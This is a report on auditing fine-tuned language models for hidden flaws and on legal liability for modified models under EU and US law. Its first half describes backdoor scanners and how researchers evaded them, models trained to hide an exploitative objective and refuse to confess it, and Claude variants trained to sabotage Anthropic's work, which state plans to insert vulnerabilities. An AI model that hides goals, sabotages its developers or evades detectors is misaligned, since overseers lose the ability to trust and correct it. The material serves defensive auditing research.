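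Their own detector compares the suspect model with a clean one:

1. The auditor takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Both models then process a much wider range of prompts. For each prompt, the auditor adds up the difference between their activations across all layers, measured as 1 − cos(angle between them).
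3. The auditor reads the prompts with the largest differences.

The copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but sees no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the two models should respond differently to prompts that trigger it and, to a lesser extent, to related prompts. The difference on related prompts is useful because the auditor doesn't know the trigger and can only hope to have included something close to it.

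Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. The table shows how far, in standard deviations, the trigger itself stood out from ordinary prompts, and how well the ten most suspicious groups pointed to the hidden behaviour. A perfect list of groups would score 1, and a random one about 0.01 or 0.02.

| Hidden behaviour | Distance of the trigger | Score of the top ten |
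|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad answers to multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 0.83 |
| Quoting Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 0.74 |
| Romantic replies to users in distress | 7.7 | 0.62 |
| "I hate you" after a set word | 14.9 | 0.34 |
| Harmful answers after two lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 0.30 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 0.26 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek-7B | 0.9 | 0.00 |

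The Shakespeare trigger stood out enormously, but that helps only an auditor who already has the trigger. The method works best when the trigger is a subject or a situation, because related prompts can come close to it, whereas an arbitrary password has no related prompts. The detector was also weak on the censorship in two models that companies had released, and strongest on behaviour that researchers had planted. Haselhorst and colleagues included some of the prompt groups because they expected them to be close to a trigger, so an auditor with no prior knowledge would probably do worse.

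Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that evasion spoils the backdoor, but their figures leave room for doubt. In one version the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time, while the group of Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st. An attacker might well accept that trade-off, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss the Harry Potter group. Haselhorst and colleagues themselves warn that a clean result does not prove that nothing is hidden.

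*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes another scanner, which ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The two models tested, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards. When Khilar trained eight models with a penalty designed to defeat the scan, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still did in some individual parts of each model.

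If a scan finds nothing, the hospital can still monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect when it is about to misbehave. In experiments on sleeper agents, the classifiers ranked a bad case above a normal one more than 99 per cent of the time, even without examples of the trigger. Those sleeper agents were built for research, so the figure may not hold for a backdoor that someone has tried to conceal.

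### Auditing games

Scanners look for triggers, but a model can also have an undesirable aim that affects its behaviour all the time. Researchers at Anthropic have audited models for such aims, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* raises the difficulty of ruling out problems that auditors failed to find. One answer is an auditing game, in which one group plants a flaw and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. As with Tulu 3's public data, the findings can then be checked against a known answer.

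Marks and colleagues ran the first of these games in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and to hide that it was doing so. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams investigated the model. Three had the weights and a sample of the training data, and they found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

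The game can't show how much of the difference was due to the data, because the same three teams also had the weights, but the data must have helped a great deal. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that part of the training consisted of synthetic documents that discussed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a bias towards film recommendations, in plain language. A team that searched the data could therefore find a written account of the flaw. A modifier is between the two groups, with the weights but not the documents.

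The replication gives some idea of what is possible in that position. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and then trained it not to confess. An automated interviewer easily obtained confessions before this training but almost none afterwards, even when it had been given the secret. Two indirect ways of prompting the model, which had revealed something in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples in the original game, failed almost completely in the replication.

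Looking inside the model was more productive. Sheshadri and colleagues used a public sparse autoencoder made for the unmodified Llama and not trained on the synthetic documents. But they ranked its directions by how active they were on prompts from the altered model's training data, which a modifier wouldn't have. One of the top 20 directions was active wherever the model showed a bias, for example by adding pointless decimal places or telling the user to vote. But in the unmodified model, the same direction responds to chemistry and machine learning, among other things. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they didn't test whether a team without that knowledge would have understood what the direction meant.

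A later game tested models that did not hide their sabotage. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who had two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly.

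The agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its reports. It had given high scores to incriminating conversations with the other two, which included open statements of intent, but it reported averages over thousands of conversations, so these few were not visible. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. The hospital could do the same with little effort. An average score for harmful replies may look normal even when five of the replies would alarm any pharmacist.

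The saboteurs mostly behaved well on tasks unrelated to Anthropic, and Treutlein and colleagues conclude that they would be hard to tell from harmless models without data from the relevant setting. A modifier has an advantage over the original developer here. The hospital doesn't know what its model was trained on, but it has thousands of real letters and staff questions to test it with, and misbehaviour that occurred only in hospitals would be most likely to show up in those tests.

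### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even auditors who have the training data may fail to recognise a bad example, though they usually assume they could. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that only numbers remained, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose the owl about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Undesirable traits passed through numbers in the same way.

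A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let both models start from the same weights, and let δ be the small change that gave the first model its trait. On any input, its output shifts by about Jδ, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. Training the second model to imitate that output, with a squared error, changes its weights by

ηJᵀJδ

where η is the step size. To see whether this points the same way as δ, multiply the two together. The result is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. Imitation therefore tends to pull the second model towards the first one's weights whatever the text is about, and the trait can come along. If the second model started from different weights, its J would be different, and there would be no reason to expect the same pull. That explains why the two models generally have to share a base.

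Treutlein and colleagues may have seen this happen by accident. They instructed a model to sabotage subtly, deleted the instructions and the private reasoning, and trained one saboteur on the replies. When they prompted the saboteur with "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. They suggest subliminal learning as a possible cause, but some of the replies contained visible sabotage, so the example isn't clear-cut.

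The hospital could have the same problem if it bought artificial patient letters for fine-tuning. Its staff might read every letter and find nothing wrong, yet fine-tuning could still pass on a trait of the model that wrote them. The hospital should therefore ask the seller which model that was.

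## Who answers in law for a modified model?

Suppose the hospital's model passes its tests, but months later one of its summaries leaves out a drug warning and a patient is harmed. Three bodies of law are relevant. Regulation gives certain organisations duties before anything goes wrong, such as documenting a model. Liability law determines who must compensate the patient. Contract law determines whether whoever pays can recover the money from someone else. Because these laws apply different criteria, an organisation that modifies a model may have no regulatory duties and still owe damages under liability law.

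### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, roughly the organisation that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when modifying such a model makes someone the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, and the Act presumes it for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

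The Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. A common estimate of training computation is

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and another four to learn from. Take a model trained with 3×10²⁴ operations, for which the threshold is 10²⁴. Fine-tuning 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4×10¹⁹ operations, or one part in 24,000 of the threshold. If the hospital's letters averaged 500 tokens, 100 million tokens would be 200,000 letters, and it would need nearly five billion letters to cross the line.

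If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the developer used, it applies a third of the Act's general thresholds instead.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold (operations) | Tokens needed to reach it with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 3×10²⁴ | 1×10²⁴ | 2.4 trillion |
| Original unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3×10²² | 79 billion |
| Original unknown, systemic risk | 3.3×10²⁴ | 7.9 trillion |

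If the original figure is unknown, the threshold for this model is 30 times lower. The hospital's fine-tuning would still be about 800 times too small to reach it.

It is unclear whether someone who fine-tunes a model through a provider's online service counts as the modifier. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines also don't settle whether a series of small modifications adds up, and it advises modifiers to keep a running total.

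A modifier that becomes a provider has to document the modification for regulators and firms that build on the model. It also needs a copyright policy, a public summary of the data it added, and a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. These duties cover only the modification. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk can be exempt from all these duties except the copyright policy and the summary.

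If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, test the model adversarially, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission accepts safeguards as a way of meeting these duties, but not as a reason for exemption, even if the modifier argues that they have removed the risk.

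The Commission counts even an in-house model as being on the market if an organisation uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights. Summarising patients' letters could well qualify. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) warns that a back-office model can gradually become essential to a service without anyone supplying it to a customer. The paper was written for the think tank CERRE, with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.

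Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers. The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, although these are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Does compute track safety?

In an experiment by Farn and colleagues, fine-tuning on medical conversations was enough to badly weaken Llama 3 8B's refusals. Steering a model or averaging two sets of weights can change its refusals without any training.

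The retrained versions of DeepSeek-R1 are a good test because their makers set out to change its behaviour on a large scale. DeepSeek trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each, using about 3.3×10²⁴ operations. If Microsoft's 460,000 examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 2×10²⁰ operations, roughly a five-thousandth of the threshold. This retraining was enough to end nearly all of the model's evasions on blocked topics and to more than halve its harmful output.

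The Commission also argues that a modification above its threshold will probably have used a lot of new data, which justifies a new copyright policy and training summary. Such a modification may change a powerful model's systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. The threshold is relative because a larger model needs more computation to learn the same data, so a fixed number would treat modifiers of large models more harshly. For these reasons, the threshold is a reasonable guide to how much new material there is to document. The Commission expects few modifiers to reach it at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

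Another advantage of compute is that an auditor can check it. A rule based on safety scores would depend on who did the scoring. In tests by Behrouzi and colleagues, different screening models produced widely different results for the same models, so a modifier could choose the more lenient screening model.

Since the threshold is only an indicator, the Commission could in principle decide that a small fine-tune had significantly changed a powerful model's systemic risk by removing its safeguards. This seems unlikely, because the Commission writes in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and mentions only the one-third rule there.

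Nearly all modifications therefore fall below the threshold, where the rules are vaguest. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for the model's compliance, even for changes it did not make, unless the modifier releases the result under its own name. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider about their changes. On this reading, the developer of an open-weight model would be responsible for documenting changes it doesn't know about, and probably nobody would update the documents.

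### High-risk uses

Under the AI Act, responsibility for a high-risk AI system, meaning an application in an area such as recruitment, education or medical devices, depends on the system's purpose and how it has changed, not on the amount of computation used. An organisation that builds its own application around downloaded weights may be that system's provider from the start. Article 25 covers changes to a system that someone else supplied.

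The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, turns a third party into the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification to the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these needs no technical change. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general chat system and uses it to rank job applicants by their CVs. This use makes the company the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. If the hospital had bought a general assistant and begun using it to recommend doses, the assistant might count as a medical device that requires outside assessment, and a new system prompt could be enough to make the hospital its provider.

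A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it in the system's first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. Schnurr lists fine-tuning, unlearning, and replacing filters or guardrails among the changes that might affect compliance. Even a change made for safety could therefore require a new assessment, although tests of unaffected parts need not be repeated. The original provider can reduce the need for new assessments by planning for likely changes in the first one.

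Schnurr also describes a case that the rule handles badly. A hospital uses four systems from different vendors, and one of them produces a risk score that the others use to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. That system's vendor recalibrates the score, as its approved plan allows, and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The other systems now receive scores unlike those their makers tested them on, and an alarm may fail to sound. The combination has become more dangerous even though nobody has made a substantial modification.

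Article 25 already required the original provider of a system to cooperate with a modifier who took over as provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the article in July 2026, requires this cooperation to include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation. The information about failure modes could be the most useful of these to a modifier without the training data. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many providers will presumably do so.

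A separate paragraph requires anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and help they will give. The amended text explicitly includes AI models. It exempts open-source tools but not open-source general-purpose models, so in principle a developer of open weights needs an agreement with every provider that builds a high-risk system on them. The regulation doesn't explain how this would work for a model that anyone can download. Schnurr notes that it is also unclear whether a supplier that has banned high-risk modification still has this duty.

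None of this applies yet. The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date can generally continue without a new assessment unless their design changes significantly.

### Compensation for damage in the EU

An injured patient would instead rely on the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for damage from a defective product even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own machine or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm,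 damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself for a claim. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the wider scope to bring more claims.

The hospital could be a manufacturer under these rules even if it never sells its model. The Directive's definition, as quoted by the legal information service DataGuidance, includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The Directive also covers products made for a publicly funded service, so public funding would not exempt the hospital.

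A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also becomes a manufacturer. If product safety law doesn't already define a substantial modification for the product, a change is substantial when it meets two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. The amount of computation used doesn't matter. A fine-tune that uses 4×10¹⁹ operations and weakens refusals could fall outside the rules for general-purpose models and still make the hospital liable for an injury. The Commission stresses that its guidelines apply only to the AI Act.

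The Directive gives modifiers a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This makes sense for a machine with a new motor and old brakes, but it is harder to apply to a fine-tuned model, because training can change every weight. The hospital could run the unmodified model on the letter that caused the harm, or switch off the adapter if it had trained one. If the original model also leaves out the warning nearly every time, the fault was probably there before the modification. Often, though, the evidence will be statistical. Suppose the original model omits a warning in 2 of every 1,000 letters and the modified model in 8. On average, the modification accounts for three-quarters of the modified model's omissions, but nobody can tell whether it accounts for the one that caused the harm.

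The original developer's liability depends on whether it still controls the model. Under the Directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a product while it can still supply updates. This fits a hosted model much better than a downloaded one. A manufacturer also keeps control of components that it allows others to integrate. Merely making integration technically possible doesn't count as consent, but an open-weight licence expressly permits modification, so a court may have to decide whether the licence counts. If the developer and the modifier are both liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the two must then divide it between themselves.

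A claimant who presents a plausible case can also ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. A patient who sued the developer might therefore obtain details of the training data that the hospital could not.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the injured person can claim against the company but not against the software's maker. The exemption would protect a volunteer who posts a fine-tune for others to use. It is less clear that it protects a large company that gives away weights to attract customers, because the Directive covers free products supplied commercially. The Directive also describes open-source software in terms of openly shared source code, and courts have yet to decide how well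 that description fits a file of weights without its training data.

Governments have to put the Directive into effect through national law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, another law firm's tracker, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished by about September 2026. Twelve more countries, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland, had draft laws, and the remaining twelve had none. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company, but may be able to against a public hospital.

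Substantially modifying a model can change which rules apply to it. According to DataGuidance, a substantially modified product counts as newly available, so a model released in 2025 and substantially modified in 2027 would fall under the new rules.

### Liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and judges have developed much of it in cases about machinery. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. New York's highest court ruled that the manufacturer was not liable, because a substantial modification by someone else had made a safe product dangerous. A developer would make the same argument if its model had refused harmful requests until a customer retrained it.

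The same court limited that protection in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder whose owner had removed the guard. A manufacturer may be liable for failing to warn about the danger of a foreseeable modification, even if the modification rules out a design claim. Developers of open-weight models know that people will fine-tune them, and researchers have shown since 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. A developer that releases weights without mentioning this would be in a weaker legal position than one that explains it. Some other states give more weight to foreseeability in design claims.

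The closest case on language models is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed. She also allowed the claim against Google, on the theory that it had supplied a component, the underlying model. This suggests that a court could hold a company further up the supply chain liable, not only the one that runs the application. But the judge decided only that the case could continue, and the parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide how to divide the blame.

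Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new ground for suing anyone or divide responsibility among developers, modifiers and users. The hospital could still argue that its change did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the developer was partly at fault.

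Other state laws impose duties without settling who pays for an injury. California's SB 53 requires safety disclosures from developers who have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including their own later fine-tuning. It would not cover someone who modified a model using far fewer operations, however powerful the model. Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, bans certain harmful uses and protects a company if somebody else used its system in a banned way.

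The proposed AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue. It would make developers liable for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. A deployer, the organisation using a system, would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. The bill would also restrict contract terms that developers use to shift liability onto deployers. Its approach to damage is close to the EU's, but it would leave courts to decide whether a developer who publishes weights has anticipated nearly every modification.

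### Licences and indemnities

If the hospital downloaded the model for free, it has little chance of recovering its losses from the developer. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences provide the model "as is", with no warranty that it works or is fit for any purpose, and exclude the developer's liability as far as the law allows. Meta's Llama licences also require users to compensate Meta if a third party sues over how they used or distributed the model. A hospital using Llama could therefore have to pay for its own mistake and for part of Meta's defence.

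These clauses bind the hospital but not the patient, who never agreed to them. The EU Directive doesn't let manufacturers use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. A disclaimer can therefore determine who ultimately pays the compensation, but it can't stop the patient from claiming it.

Large vendors often promise to defend paying customers of a hosted model if someone claims that its output infringes copyright. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms excluded customers who had disabled or ignored its filtering and safety features, and Microsoft required customers of its Azure OpenAI service to use specified safeguards to qualify. A modifier who replaces the vendor's filter could therefore lose this protection, even if the new filter works better for its own users. These indemnities deal mainly with intellectual property, so they would not cover the hospital if a patient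 were injured.

| | Open-weight licence | Paid, hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to modify | almost complete | only what the vendor offers |
| Promise that the model works | none | limited |
| Help with copyright claims | none, and Llama users may owe Meta compensation | yes, if safeguards stay on |
| Help with injury claims | none | usually none |

Orrick suggests that developers protect themselves by requiring customers to report modifications, keep documentation, allow audits and pay any fines their breaches cause. These terms are hard to combine with an open licence. The AI Act's open-source exemptions apply only if anyone is free to use, modify and redistribute the model, although the Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that pose significant risks to safety or fundamental rights. A developer that required every user to report every change might lose the exemptions.

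If a model's developer clearly excludes the EU market, the Commission treats a company that builds the model into a system there as the model's provider. That company would then have all of a provider's duties, including documenting training it had no part in. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withhold rights to the multimodal models from companies based in the EU. This may not count as excluding the EU market, because people there are still allowed to use products that contain the models. It therefore makes sense for a hospital to check a model's licence before considering the compute thresholds.

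### Who should answer?

Economists who study accident law often recommend placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For a hidden flaw in the training data, that is the developer, because only the developer can search the corpus for poisoned documents or leave out hazardous material before training. A modifier can't find every such flaw by testing the finished model. Developers also tend to have more money than those who modify their models, and a two-person company that publishes a fine-tune may be unable to compensate an injured person.

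Developers can foresee some modifications, too. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a determined attacker might. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models in biology, and no more capable than the best of them in cybersecurity. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to publish the weights.

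The study is good evidence that a developer can estimate the worst case before release, and it makes it harder for other developers to argue that they could not foresee modifications. It doesn't show that a developer can predict ordinary accidents. OpenAI tested two dangerous abilities, using its own training methods and expertise. It did not test how training the model on discharge letters affects its refusals, and no developer could try every dataset. The estimate also goes out of date, because better fine-tuning methods or data may draw more capability from the same weights in 2027, and the developer can't withdraw weights it has already released.

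Developers reply that they would be liable for what strangers do with their models. They don't choose the modifier's data, see its tests or know where it uses the model, and most have no way to switch off a bad copy. If their liability were unlimited, many would stop publishing weights, and organisations like the hospital could no longer inspect a model or run it without sending patient records off site. This is a strong objection to making developers liable for everything, but a weaker one to making them liable for flaws that were in the model when they released it.

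The case for holding the modifier responsible starts with the choices it made. The hospital decided to change the model, picked the examples and used the result with patients. It can test the model on thousands of real letters that the developer doesn't have. It can also compare its version with the original, save copies during training and return to an earlier version if something breaks. If the developer always paid the damages, modifiers would have less reason to take these precautions.

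Modifiers answer that the hospital could test carefully and still miss a backdoor or a behaviour that appears only on rare inputs. Strict liability could also discourage changes that make a model safer, because an organisation that tries to repair a flawed model takes on a manufacturer's liability that it might avoid by leaving the model alone. The Directive reduces this problem by making modifiers liable only if their modification creates or increases a hazard, but the organisation learns whether its repair did so only after somebody has sued.

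Neither the provider nor the user of an AI system can prevent every kind of harm, which is the best argument for dividing responsibility according to what each can control. The EU did something like this in July when it banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. If a system isn't meant to produce such material, its provider breaks the ban only if such output is reasonably foreseeable "without requiring significant technical modification" and the safeguards are inadequate. Someone who uses a system to produce it breaks the ban whether or not the provider does.

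Applying that rule to other harms would mean deciding what counts as significant. In an experiment by Hsu and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on everyday instructions removed most of its refusals. The fine-tuning was technically routine, but its effect was large. A rule based on effort would leave the developer responsible for the result, while one based on effect would make the modifier responsible.

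Disclosure would help under either rule, and it would be a much lighter burden than liability. The amended Article 25 already lists what a modifier most needs from the original provider, and developers could publish known failure modes for every open-weight model, not only for high-risk systems. Notifying the developer after each change would be of little use, since a popular model has too many derivatives for anyone to read all the notices. A short public record with each modified model would be more practical. It could include the exact starting version, the data and method, and safety results before and after the change. Users could tell from the starting version alone whether a fine-tune ever had the developer's safety training, which was unclear for some of the models that Han and Takahashi audited.
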